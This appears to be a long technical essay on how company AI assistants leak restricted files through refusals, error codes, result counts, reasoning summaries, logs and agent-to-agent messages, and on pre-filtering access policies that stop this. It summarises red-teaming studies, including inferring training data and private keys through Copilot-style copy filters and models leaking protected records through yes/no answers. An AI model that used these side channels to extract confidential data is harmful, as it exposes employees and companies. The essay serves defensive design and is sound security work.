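A fixed notice under every answer would reduce both problems. It could read, "This answer uses only files you can open. To ask about other records, contact the records team." Because the notice is the same whether or not a restricted file exists, it reveals nothing about Project Heron. The records team would also need to answer questions about a redundancy list the same way whether or not one exists.

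For most files, showing the full title with a button to request access is probably worth the small disclosure. Leaving the file out and showing a fixed notice is safer for mergers, redundancies and disciplinary cases, where knowing that the file exists can cause most of the harm. Placeholders suit records whose existence is no secret but whose titles contain private details, such as a customer's name in a complaint.

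## What refusals and error messages give away

A refusal appears only some of the time, and it leaks information if the decision to refuse depends on the secret. Its wording often matters less than when the system refuses.

If the sales employee asks for the Heron plan by name, the reply "I found a file but cannot share it" confirms that the file exists, much as Copilot's reply about Project Bunny confirmed that an email existed. "You lack permission" confirms it only if the system reserves that reply for real files. If the system first checks whether the employee may open anything in the board's folder, it will give the same reply for any file name in that folder, real or invented.

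Even "No such file", which looks safer, gives information away if the system uses it only when it is true. This reply would end the rumour about Project Heron, and a different one would confirm it. "I cannot help with that" can also be revealing, even though it doesn't mention files. If the company has put "Aldermoor" on a list of blocked words, an employee who asks about ten competitors will get nine answers and a refusal for Aldermoor.

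### How a refusal can expose a number

Database researchers studied this problem long before AI assistants existed. Some databases keep individual records private but let users ask for totals, averages and maximums. A program called an auditor checks each question and refuses any whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose someone's data. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that the refusals themselves can expose that data.

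Suppose three people have bonuses of a, b and c, in thousands of pounds. A user asks for the largest of the three, and the system answers 9. The user then asks for the larger of a and b. There are two possibilities:

- If a or b is 9, the answer is 9. This leaves c unknown, since it could be anything up to 9, so the system answers.
- If a and b are both below 9, the answer might be 7. This would show that c is 9, because somebody must have the 9. The system therefore refuses.

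The user can work through the same two cases and see that the system refuses only in the second. A refusal therefore proves that c is 9, the fact it was meant to hide.

A refusal can expose everyone at once. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example in which a user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The system refuses. The largest number can't be below 5, because the total would then be less than 15. If it were 7, the system could safely have answered, because the numbers could be 7, 6 and 2, or 7, 4 and 4, in any order. The answer exposes someone only if the largest number is 5, so the user can infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

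A refusal can also reveal restricted information later, when a user combines it with another answer. Suppose every number is between 0 and 100, and the system refuses any answer that would narrow a number down to a range of one unit. It refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so the user can infer that both are within one unit of 0 or both are within one unit of 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third, and the system answers 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50. The system answered the second question because it didn't account for what its refusal had revealed.

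A check of past answers would miss all three leaks if it left out the refused questions. A live auditor has to count each refusal as something the user has learned.

### Deciding to refuse without looking at the secret

Kenthapadi and colleagues' remedy is *simulatable auditing*, in which the system decides whether to refuse using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has. The method is named for its requirement that a simulator with only the user's information must be able to reproduce every decision. Because the user could have predicted each refusal, they learn nothing new about the data from it.

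In the bonus example, the system would check every set of bonuses whose maximum is 9. In some of these, such as 7, 4 and 9, giving the larger of a and b would expose c, so the system refuses the question whatever the real bonuses are. The drawback is that it also refuses when a is 9 and the answer would have been harmless.

Refusing every question whose answer might expose someone can block many harmless answers. Suppose a database records whether each employee has had a disciplinary warning, and a manager asks how many people in a team have had one. If everyone has, the count exposes them all. This could be true of any team, so the system would have to refuse every such count. Shmatikov's slides suggest that an auditor for such data should consider the actual values, but then its refusals could again leak information about those values. A practical system would have to accept some small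 risk of exposure, set in advance, or add noise to its answers.

Simulatability suits permissions better than statistics, because employees usually know their own role. If only HR staff may ask about disciplinary files, a sales employee can predict a refusal for every colleague, so the refusal reveals neither the text of a file nor who has one. A rule that refuses whenever a search finds a disciplinary file also protects the text, but it isn't simulatable, and each refusal reveals that the colleague has a file.

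### Refusing, lying or combining the two

A system could also protect a secret by giving a false answer. In 1983, Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet examined how a database could answer questions without revealing secrets. Their work helped start the field of *controlled query evaluation* (CQE), in which a program called a censor compares each possible answer with what the user already knows. If the answer would let the user infer a secret, the censor withholds it or substitutes a false one.

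Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* gives the example of a job applicant database that may reveal that an applicant doesn't have cancer, but not that an applicant does. A censor keeps a log of what the user knows, starting with any background knowledge, and works out what the user could infer from each new answer. For every true secret, it must ensure that a possible database in which that secret isn't true would have produced the same replies. The paper assumes that the user knows the list of possible secrets and the censor's rules, so the protection doesn't depend on hiding how the censor works.

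A censor that protects secrets only by refusing to answer must sometimes refuse even when the answer is not secret. If it refused to say whether an applicant has cancer only when the answer was yes, every refusal would reveal that the applicant has cancer. It must therefore refuse for healthy applicants as well.

Even a truthful "I don't know" can reveal restricted information. Suppose a company leaves an employee's next review date blank only when that person is under investigation. Answering "I don't know" to a question about the date would then reveal the investigation. Biskup and Weibert's censor uses three kinds of extra refusal to prevent such inferences, and they prove that a safe censor of this type needs at least three.

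Lying has the advantage that the user may not notice anything is hidden, but the lies have to be consistent. Suppose the assistant confirms to an employee that the merger partner is one of three rivals, Aldermoor, Bexley or Corran, then answers "no" about each one. The employee will know that at least one answer was false. A censor that lies and never refuses must therefore also deny that the partner is one of the three, even though confirming this wouldn't identify the partner.

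*Controlled query evaluation for enforcing confidentiality in complete information systems* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2004) compares refusing, lying and a combination of both. It considers each method for users who do and don't know the policy, and for policies that hide only a "yes" or hide both answers, which makes 12 cases. The combined method lies when only the true answer would reveal a secret, and refuses when "yes" and "no" both would.

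In the merger example, the combined censor can confirm that the partner is one of the three companies. If the employee asks about Aldermoor first, it answers "no". It then refuses to answer about Bexley, because "yes" would name Bexley and "no" would leave only Corran, and it refuses to answer about Corran for the same reason. The employee gets the same replies whichever company is the partner, so someone who knows the method learns nothing from them. Someone who doesn't know it will wrongly rule out Aldermoor.

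The later paper *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability (extended version)* (2020) states the guarantee in terms close to noninterference. A censor must always return the answers it would return for some database without confidential data. Several censors can meet this standard while revealing different facts. For example, if employees may learn that Kim works on Project Heron or that Heron is a merger, but not both, one censor could reveal the first fact and another the second.

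*Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) studies a method that gives only the answers on which all the most informative censors agree, which avoids having to choose between them. In this example, the system would confirm neither fact about Kim and Heron. But if the employee asked whether at least one of them was true, both censors would answer yes, so the system would too. If only one were true, the system could have confirmed it, so the employee can infer that both are. The paper proves that the method is safe for simple questions but not for either/or questions like this one. A stricter version, which answers only from the facts that every censor would release, is safe for both.

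### May an assistant falsely say that it found nothing?

A false "nothing found" would hide the Heron plan well from the sales employee, who has no right to know about it. But unlike withholding information, a false answer may stop a person from looking elsewhere. An HR manager who is told that there is no redundancy list might start a second one, or give a wrong answer to an employment tribunal. Biskup and Weibert make a similar point about hospitals, where doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication.

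False answers also make true ones less useful. Once staff discover that the assistant sometimes denies that real files exist, they have to doubt every "nothing found" reply, even about routine topics like expense policies.

A system can instead use truthful wording that covers both forbidden and missing records. Google's *Authorization checks*, a design rule for the company's programming interfaces, requires services to tell users that they lack permission for the resource "(or it might not exist)". Google Cloud's *Permission error messages* includes an error with almost the same wording. In the forum thread *404 when 403 was expected*, an administrator of GitLab, a service for storing code, describes restoring an older message that also covered both possibilities. Using one fixed response for forbidden and missing records is called *uniform refusal*.

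An assistant could say, "I found nothing in the files you can open." If it searched only those files, this is true whether or not the Heron plan exists.

The honesty problem is much harder if the system puts the plan in the model's prompt and tells the model to keep it secret. If the employee then asks, "Are you leaving anything out?", the model has to lie, reveal something or refuse in a way that invites suspicion. If the plan never reached the model, it can truthfully reply that it can't see files the employee isn't allowed to open. This is a strong reason to apply permissions before the search. There is then very little need for false denials, because the honest reply protects the plan just as well.

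### Why websites answer "not found" for pages that exist

Web servers have used uniform refusals for years. A server that can't or won't supply a page returns a numbered code under HTTP, the rules that browsers and servers use to communicate. Code 403 ("Forbidden") means that the server understood the request but refuses it, and 404 ("Not Found") usually means that the page doesn't exist. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, explains that a server may send 404 instead of 403 if its owner doesn't want to acknowledge that a page exists.

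Returning 404 for a resource that exists isn't a lie under the HTTP standard. API Handyman's *Choosing HTTP status codes Series* points out that the standard's definition of 404 includes cases where the server "is not willing to disclose that one exists". Anyone who knows the definition can't tell whether the resource is missing or hidden, but many people who see "Not Found" don't know it and will take the words literally.

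According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API*, GitHub returns 404 (Not Found) to avoid confirming that private repositories exist. JFrog's *Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources* describes a platform that reveals by default that a protected resource exists, though customers can set it to return 404 instead. API Handyman reports an informal Twitter poll in which 54% of respondents said they would return 403 (Forbidden) for a resource belonging to someone else, and 24% said they would return 404.

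Google returns "permission denied" where GitHub returns "not found" (404). It does so even when the resource doesn't exist, unless the user is allowed to see what else is stored in the same place. Google argues that the 404 approach makes faults harder to diagnose, because someone who is gradually gaining permissions sees "not found" at first and "permission denied" only after gaining enough of them. Both approaches can hide a resource equally well, because each gives an outsider the same reply whether or not the resource exists.

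Google requires services to check permission before anything else about the request. Otherwise, an employee who asked for page 40 of the Heron plan might get the error "page number too high", which would confirm that the file exists and has fewer than 40 pages.

A different operation can still reveal what a uniform refusal hides. Suppose the employee can't see the files in a folder but can save new ones there. If they try to save a file as "Project Heron" and the system replies that the name is taken, they learn that a file with that name exists. Google knows about this problem but tells developers not to make one operation check the permissions for another, because such logic is complicated and can easily cause accidental leaks. A company could avoid this leak by letting the system choose the underlying file names.

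### Neither confirm nor deny

Public bodies face a similar problem with freedom-of-information requests. Suppose people ask a police force whether it has them under surveillance. If the force tells most of them that it has no records, but refuses to answer a few, those few can guess that they are under surveillance.

In the United States, an agency can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA gave this response when the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records about its efforts to keep the story out of the press. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 normally requires a public authority to say whether it holds the requested information, but some exemptions remove this duty.

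An agency's refusal to confirm or deny that it holds records works only if the agency also gives that answer when there are no records. This is difficult because organisations are tempted to reassure people when they have nothing to hide. A company's press office might deny a false rumour about buying Bexley, deny another about Corran, and then say "no comment" about Aldermoor. Each honest denial makes the "no comment" stronger evidence that the Aldermoor rumour is true.

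The same applies to an assistant. To hide one merger, it has to give the same reply to every question about possible mergers, including absurd ones. It also has to recognise such questions from their wording, because if it checks whether the search found a merger plan, the reply will again depend on the secret.

### How a filter can reveal the text it blocks

Some refusals are not shown to the user. To stop a language model from copying its training data, a developer can add a filter that compares the model's output with that data. If the next token would complete a matching run of, say, 20 tokens, the filter makes the model choose another token, and the user sees only the changed text.

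Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that a filter that stops a model from reproducing long passages of its training data can reveal what is in that data. If the filter works perfectly, any long enough passage that the model writes can't have been in the data. Proving that a passage was in the data is harder, because the model may leave it out just because other words were more likely. The researchers therefore created conditions in which a capable model would almost certainly write the passage, so if it didn't, the filter was almost always the reason. Where users can switch the filter off, they can compare the output with and without it.

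The result is near-perfect membership inference, much more accurate than the usual attacks on large language models. The filter has already checked for membership, so the observer no longer has to infer it from small differences in probability.

The researchers tested the idea on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose filter users could turn on or off. They took code that developers had added at different times to tqdm, a popular public project. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce all the code added after October 2021 but much less of the older code. This suggested that GitHub had last collected training data in October 2021, which matched the date for other OpenAI models of the time. The attack succeeded even though GitHub hadn't published how the filter worked and the filter seemed to block near matches as well as exact ones. The test exposed no secrets because the code was public.

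In a second experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues built a filter containing every 20-token sequence in the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. They then added 1,000 private keys, the long random codes that people use to log in to servers, to the filter but not to the training data. The attack still recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries. The attacker needed to know only the standard line of text that begins every such key file.

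All the leaked information about the keys therefore came from the filter. Success rates were 89.8% to 90.3% across all three model sizes, which also suggests that the filter mattered more than the model. The researchers point out that training the model with differential privacy wouldn't help. That method limits what the model learns from each record, but the filter reads the records directly.

Filters that look for suspicious users can leak in a similar way. Some systems store every user's queries and reject new ones that closely resemble them, because attackers often send many slight variations of one image or text. Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a filter with 1,000 images submitted as if by other users and 1,000 that had not been submitted. The filter rejected every image in the first group and none in the second, so an observer could tell whether someone else had sent a particular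 image. They suggest that the filter could wait for a random number of similar queries before rejecting one, but they didn't test this. Tracking each user separately would stop the leak, but an attacker could then avoid detection by using several accounts.

The Copilot finding describes an old version of the product. GitHub has since added a feature that can show users which public repositories contain code matching a suggestion, so a match no longer has to be hidden. GPT-Neo is also long out of date, but better models probably wouldn't make this kind of filter safer. The attack depends on the model reliably writing what the observer expects, which newer models tend to do better.

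Developers have also begun to use similar filters on retrieved documents, such as the one Liu and colleagues tested, which guards against copying runs of eight tokens. The leak could be more serious there because a company's files are private. An employee with a page supposedly taken from the Heron plan could check whether it is genuine by seeing if the assistant can reproduce it. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't test document stores, so it is unclear how well this would work.

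### The cost of uniform refusal

Uniform refusal makes honest mistakes harder to fix. In *Feature Request*, a thread on GitHub's forum, a developer got a 404 error after sending a badly formed access token and was confused at first because the web address was correct. GitHub's documentation now advises people to check their login details if they get a 404 for something they know exists, but this doesn't help people who are unsure whether it exists.

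A uniform refusal can still be helpful if any extra information it gives depends only on the request. Google Cloud's error messages typically include the permission required, the account that made the request and a link to a troubleshooting page. A company's assistant could reply, "Only the board and its advisers can search for merger documents. If you need access, contact the company secretary." This explains the rule without revealing whether any merger documents exist.

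*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or suggested an alternative.

Li and colleagues' study also shows why a system that needs uniform refusals shouldn't let its language model write them. They sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given: none, a lack of ability, the provider's rules, or ethics. The models differed in how they refused, and some refusals included apologies, moral criticism or offers of other help. In 2% of cases, a separate safety filter blocked the request and the user got an error instead of a reply.

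The reason a model gives for refusing could reveal whether it has access to a restricted file. "I don't have access to that" suggests that it doesn't, while "I'm not allowed to discuss that" suggests that it does. A developer can instruct the model to refuse with one fixed sentence, but a user might ask for the reply in French or ask why the model refused. The model may then write a new reply, and if the file is in the prompt, it can affect every word of that reply.

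It is safer for ordinary software, rather than the model, to send the fixed text, and to keep the plan out of the conversation. The other output components also have to match. Identical text doesn't protect the information if only one reply includes `guardrail: intervened` or if one consistently takes longer.

Even if an assistant words every refusal identically, how often it refuses can reveal restricted information. Suppose an unreliable filter makes an assistant refuse 30% of questions about Project Heron if the plan exists and 20% if it doesn't. An employee who thinks there is a 10% chance that the plan exists would raise this to only 14% after one refusal. But after 400 different questions, they should expect about 120 refusals if the plan exists and 80 if it doesn't. If they conclude that the plan exists when they count at least 100 refusals, and that it doesn't otherwise, they will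 be right about 99% of the time, assuming that refusals are independent.

A filter that blocks one question will probably block a similar one, so real refusals are less independent than this, and the employee might need many more questions. To remove the leak, the company has to make the two refusal rates equal, for example by refusing merger questions from everyone except the board and its advisers, whether or not a merger plan exists.

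## Why an access policy should cover the whole output

A company could equalise its refusal rates, correct its counts and remove restricted titles, and still reveal the Heron plan through something nobody thought to check, such as the token count on a bill. This is the practical reason for having one access policy that covers everything a system returns. The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever receives an output can read and store every part of it.
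2. Any part computed from restricted data may carry information about that data.
3. A policy that checks only the answer text leaves the other parts ungoverned.
4. Parts that are safe alone may reveal a secret together.

A policy meant to keep restricted information from an observer therefore has to cover every part of the output the observer receives, both separately and in combination. This applies only to information the company wants to keep from that observer. If everyone may know that a catering contract exists, this argument doesn't require hiding its title.

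### What an outsider can observe

Web pages often receive more data than they display. *API 03:2023*, a summary of an OWASP rule for programming interfaces (APIs), describes a design in which the interface returns a whole database record and the page shows only the parts that users need. An attacker can call the interface directly and read the rest. The sales employee could also read it with a browser's built-in developer tools.

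An output component is *publicly exposed* if anyone who lacks permission for the restricted information can observe the component, even if it never appears on a screen. The "public" may be a single sales employee. A page that only the five people on Project Heron can open isn't publicly exposed, even if it displays the whole plan.

By this definition, a company assistant may expose much more than its answers, sources and scores:

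| Output component | How an outsider could observe it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Interface fields hidden from the page | Browser tools or a direct call to the interface | The title of a source that the page leaves out |
| Usage figures | A bill, or a token count returned with the reply | A ten-word question that uses 9,000 input tokens probably brought a long document into the prompt |
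| Error codes | Any program that calls the service | "Input too long" appears for Project Heron but not for an invented project |
| Reasoning summaries | A panel beside the answer | "This user isn't one of the five people on the project" |
| Tool logs | A list of the assistant's actions | The path of a file that the assistant tried to open |
| Share pages | A link to a saved conversation | Sources that the sender may open but the reader may not |
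| Notifications | An email or a phone's lock screen | "Your summary of the Aldermoor plan is ready" |
| Logs open to customers | An administrator's dashboard | Questions that board members asked about redundancies |

Several of these components reach people who never asked the question, such as members of a Teams channel where a summary is posted, so the system has to check each reader's permissions. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) argues that defences should take account of who is about to receive information. It cites research in which models recognised sensitive content 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions.

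An access policy should protect even the fields that hardly anyone reads, because one curious employee could find restricted information in them, and a program can read every field of every reply. Stored outputs can also become more revealing with time. An employee might save a log containing the word "Heron" in March and learn nothing from it until June, when a colleague mentions that Heron is a merger and it is too late for the company to take the log back.

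### Even a one-word reply can carry information

A system can read restricted data and return something that reveals nothing about it. If it reads the Heron plan and replies "Request received", as it does to every request, the reply carries no information about the plan. This is consistent with the second premise, which is only that a part *may* carry information. However, the fact that a part is short does not show that it is harmless.

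Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, put three invented personal records in each model's prompt and told the model to give the logged-in user only that user's own data. Gemma 4 31B never disclosed another person's identity number or diagnosis when asked directly. But when the user asked whether the other person was older than them, the model's yes-or-no answer was correct 96% of the time. A filter that searches for identity numbers would not flag these answers.

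Refusals also revealed information, as in Kenthapadi and colleagues' bonus example. When asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with reasoning on refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. A user who put the chance of a diagnosis at 50% could raise that estimate to 75% after a refusal.

### What a check on the answer misses

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, in what is called a *reasoning trace*. Some services return the trace or a summary of it. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret and told them to reveal it only to users who supplied a password. In 500 direct requests without the correct password, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers never contained the secret or the password, but the reasoning summaries that its API returned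 often contained the password. In one case, a user who had forgotten the password asked for a campfire story. The model politely refused, but the summary included the story's title and the password.

In all four families of open reasoning models that Otroshi Shahreza tested, some replies had protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. These made up 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. For Qwen3 8B, switching on reasoning cut the share of answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, so a company that tested only answers would think privacy had improved. But 65% of replies leaked when the reasoning was counted too. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Only instructions protected the data in these tests, so the rates don't apply to a system that removes forbidden records before the model reads them.

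When several AI agents share a task, they also send each other messages. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much sensitive data these messages contain. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, such as booking a follow-up appointment for a patient. Each scenario typically included 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed only about three. Two experts in the relevant domain decided which fields were necessary.

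Five models attempted each task, both as a single agent and as a pair in which one agent delegated work to the other. After excluding 21 failed runs, the researchers had 4,979 pairs of results. They counted a leak whenever an unnecessary field appeared. To find leaks, they searched for planted markers and known formats, such as credit card numbers, and used a language model to detect paraphrases.

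| Where unnecessary data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of these places, two agents | 68.9% |

Using two agents reduced leaks in the final output but increased the number of runs with a leak anywhere. In 41.7% of all runs, the messages or memory leaked while the final output was clean. An output check would miss these runs, which make up about 60% of the runs that leaked. The paper describes the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but it is a share of all runs. In a separate test, filtering the final output cut leaks there from 48% to 1%, while leaks in the messages and memory stayed at 31%.

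These figures are a poor guide to how often a current system leaks. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and their results varied widely. Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. Smaller tests without attacks found leaks in 28% to 35% of cases. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks in the main test, but 69.3% of that test's runs without attacks also leaked.

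Sharing too much is also different from disclosing a secret. If two agents exchange a patient's diagnosis and nobody else can read the message, no outsider has learned anything. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept this, but argue that unnecessary sharing may break data protection rules and makes a later breach more likely. An access policy is concerned with who can read the messages. If an administrator without access to patient records can open the log, the messages are exposed to someone not permitted to see them.

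There is good evidence that a company can't tell whether a model's whole output is discreet by checking only its answers. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) scored answers and reasoning traces separately for four models on 1,000 tasks each. Both leaked in 2,855 cases, only the trace in 440, and only the answer in 402. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), which examined 200 leaks by hand, found that leaks in reasoning and in answers had different causes and needed different remedies.

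An answer check does no harm if the restricted data never entered the computation, but a company that excludes the data beforehand already has a policy that covers the whole output. The answer check is then just an extra precaution.

### Harmless parts that reveal a secret together

Parts of an output that each pass their own check can still reveal restricted information when combined, as with the disguised hit count and the random digit that reveals it. The parts can also come from different assistants. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three company databases. One links customer numbers to names, another links customer numbers to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. By combining them, an observer can work out that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition,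 and that he may be worried about his heart.

The researchers built 119 scenarios in which each agent held one harmless table and an attacker questioned the agents in turn. When the agents only reasoned step by step about each question, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. The attacker started with a correct plan for combining the answers, so a real observer would probably do worse.

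Limiting what each agent reveals isn't enough to control what the whole system reveals. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses chains of agents in which each agent's output may reveal only a set number of bits about that agent's own secret. Even if every agent keeps to its limit, the chain can leak considerably more, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced.

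A company's access policy should cover everything its own systems have told a person, including earlier replies and replies from other assistants. No company can control every combination of information, since observers also read newspapers and talk to colleagues, but it can control what it adds to their knowledge.

### What existing security rules require

Four published rules cover parts of this problem, and the Heron record shows where each one stops.

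OWASP's API3:2023 comes closest to a policy for every field. According to *broken object property level authorization*, a repost of its prevention advice, developers should return only the properties a user may access, and select them individually instead of returning whole records. They should also check responses against a fixed format and return as little as the business needs. A developer who followed this advice would remove the Heron plan's title, link and label. But the rule covers who may see a property, not what data the property came from. Every employee may see `results_found`, so the count of 2 could pass the check even though it includes a restricted file.

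OWASP's 2025 entry on sensitive information disclosure, written specifically for language models, recommends that developers keep sensitive data out of training, give each user or process only the data it needs, and consider adding noise to outputs. It also warns that models may not follow restrictions in their instructions. Limiting access to data would prevent most of the leaks in the Heron record if the company applied those limits before the search. But the entry doesn't mention relevance scores, result counts, source titles or the information in a refusal, so a developer who used it as a checklist could miss all of them.

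The other two rules come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of weaknesses in software and hardware. MITRE's *CWE-203* covers any difference in a product's behaviour that gives an unauthorised person security-relevant information. In its main example, a login page shows different messages for an unknown username and an incorrect password, so an attacker can find out which usernames exist. The entry recommends that developers keep messages consistent, include few details, and consider what would happen if attackers could view the logs.

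This is close to noninterference, and it covers response times as well as text. But the entry's advice is mostly about error messages and separating sensitive parts of a system. A developer would have to work out how to apply it to a relevance score that drops from 7.21 to 6.81.

MITRE's *CWE-1230* describes products that block access to sensitive data but not to metadata derived from it, such as search indices and statistical reports. It gives the example of an attacker who searches for terms unique to one person. This closely matches the document-frequency leak in Elasticsearch. But the entry lists no remedies, and its description fits refusals only loosely.

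These four rules support most of the argument. A company could cite API3:2023 as a reason to check every field, and the CWE entries as a reason to check where each field comes from and how it varies. None of the four includes a requirement to check whether fields that pass separately reveal a secret together, so the company would have to add that requirement itself.

### The costs of covering everything

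Restricting the whole output can make a system less accountable. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists accountability as a security objective alongside confidentiality. Accountability includes being able to audit a system, trace its sources and explain its actions. Suppose an assistant recommends against promoting an employee because of a confidential complaint. Hiding the reasoning protects the person who complained, but it also prevents the employee from discovering that the complaint was about someone else with the same name.

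A policy can set different rules for different observers, so an auditor could see the full reasoning, sources and logs while the employee sees only what they are allowed to know. This helps only if the auditor is independent of the manager who made the decision and the employee can ask for a review. Even then, the employee has to trust the auditor's account instead of checking the evidence, which may be a good reason not to use secret evidence at all in decisions about people's jobs or benefits.

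The burden on developers also looks severe. For a response with 12 components and four kinds of user, developers must make 48 decisions about who may see what. The components can combine in 4,095 ways, far too many to review individually.

A company that computes the whole output from files the user may open doesn't need to review those combinations for leaks from the excluded files. It can concentrate on the few components that have to use restricted data, and on signals such as response time. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that leaks from logs, memories and tool outputs need different fixes, so one policy may still require several mechanisms.

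Strict policies can also block legitimate work. In the tests by Patil and colleagues, agents that tried to guess a questioner's intentions blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive questions. But they completed only 53% to 62% of harmless tasks, compared with 64% to 76% when they simply reasoned step by step. Agents that shared their question histories and let any one of them veto an answer did better, blocking 86% to 90% of sensitive questions and completing 66% to 70% of harmless tasks.

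El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a filter that removed unnecessary fields from messages and memory. It cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, banning agents from sharing any sensitive data reduced success to between 35% and 65%. A hospital might accept a loss of about five percentage points, but a system that fails at half its tasks would be of little use.

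Much of this loss comes from making models guess what is sensitive or what a user intends, or from withholding data that a task needs. A policy based on permissions requires less guessing, and ordinary software can apply the permissions more safely than the model can. In the password test by Sam and colleagues, GPT-4o never revealed the secret to users without the password, but it also withheld the secret from about 17% of users who gave the right one.

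### Matching protection to harm

The cost is hardest to justify when a leak would do little damage. Suppose a hidden field raises the chance that an outsider discovers a secret by one in 1,000. If the secret is a merger, and early news of it would cost the company £5 million, the field adds £5,000 to the expected loss, which is enough to justify some careful engineering. If the secret is a catering contract worth £500 to a competitor, the field adds only 50p, and the company probably shouldn't spend money protecting it.

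*AgentLeak* includes a scale that weights harm by type of data: 1 for a diagnosis or social security number, 0.8 for a salary, and 0.5 for an email address or phone number. Its main results don't use these weights because they record only whether each channel leaked, not which fields it revealed. The scale is a useful start, but context can matter more than type. Revealing an email address usually does little harm, unless it belongs to Aldermoor's lawyer and appears in the sales employee's search results.

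A company should therefore grade each record, or group of records, by the harm that disclosure to a particular observer would cause. Grading the fields themselves is less reliable, since an edit date may be harmless for a canteen menu and revealing for a merger plan. A policy for the sales employee could extend the choice between full titles, placeholders and omission to the rest of the output:

| Harm from disclosure | Example | What the employee may learn | Treatment of the other components |
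|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An old catering contract | The title, and how to request access | Counts and logs may include it |
| Moderate | A customer's complaint | That a complaint exists, but not who made it | Totals may include it if they don't identify the customer |
| High | The Heron plan | Nothing, including whether it exists | Nothing the employee can observe may depend on it |

The company should review its grades from time to time. Once the merger is public, the plan's existence is no longer secret, although its list of redundancies may still be.

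The system also has to apply the grades before it searches. If it hid relevance scores only when a high-harm file matched the question, the employee would soon notice that the scores disappear for questions about Aldermoor.

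## How to build a policy that covers every field

A policy that covers every field must first set when the system removes files the user can't open. Suppose a company has 1,000 files, and the sales employee may open 600 of them. The employee's question matches 40 files, including six restricted ones, and two of the ten best matches are about Project Heron. The system could remove restricted files before the search begins, or it could remove them from the search results just before the model reads those results.

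| Step | Post-filtering | Filtering before the model | Pre-filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and word statistics | All 1,000 files | All 1,000 files | The 600 permitted files |
| Matches counted | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| Top ten | Eight permitted files and two Heron files | Eight permitted files and two Heron files | Ten permitted files |
| Files the model reads | All ten | The eight permitted files | Ten permitted files |
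| Left to remove at the end | Two titles, and any trace of the files in other fields | Any trace in the count, scores and order | Nothing |

OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to a tool for managing permissions, recommends the approach in the middle column. The retriever collects candidate files, OpenFGA checks which of them the user may view, and the model receives only those. This keeps the text of the Heron plan out of the answer. But the search ranks every file before this check, so the two Heron files still push two permitted files out of the top ten.

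OpenFGA can also list every file a user may open. For a large collection, this takes much less computation than checking files one by one. The guide's method compares this list with the search results after the search. A developer could instead pre-filter by giving the list to the search engine at the start, as long as the engine also takes its word statistics only from the listed files.

Pre-filtering closes several leaks at once because the ranking, count, citation numbers, label and answer can't depend on a file that the search never passes on. With post-filtering, developers have to correct each of these separately, and remember to do the same for any field added later, such as a list of related topics.

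### What filtering first costs

Büttcher and Clarke measured the overhead of pre-filtering in the second of their two search designs. A search index stores a list of the places where each word occurs. Before the ranking software receives a list, a component called the security manager removes entries for files the user may not open.

When the user could open every file, the first version was 54% slower than post-filtering if the lists came from disk and 74% slower if they were already in memory. It was 22% to 30% slower when the user could open half the files, and 18% to 36% faster when the user could open 10% of them.

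Much of the delay came from applying the same restriction several times within one search. Applying it once, as late as was safe, produced the much smaller slowdown of 12% to 17% described earlier. The slowdown therefore mainly affects people who can open most of the files. These tests used word search on a 2005 computer, so they are only a rough guide to the slowdown in a system that searches embeddings.

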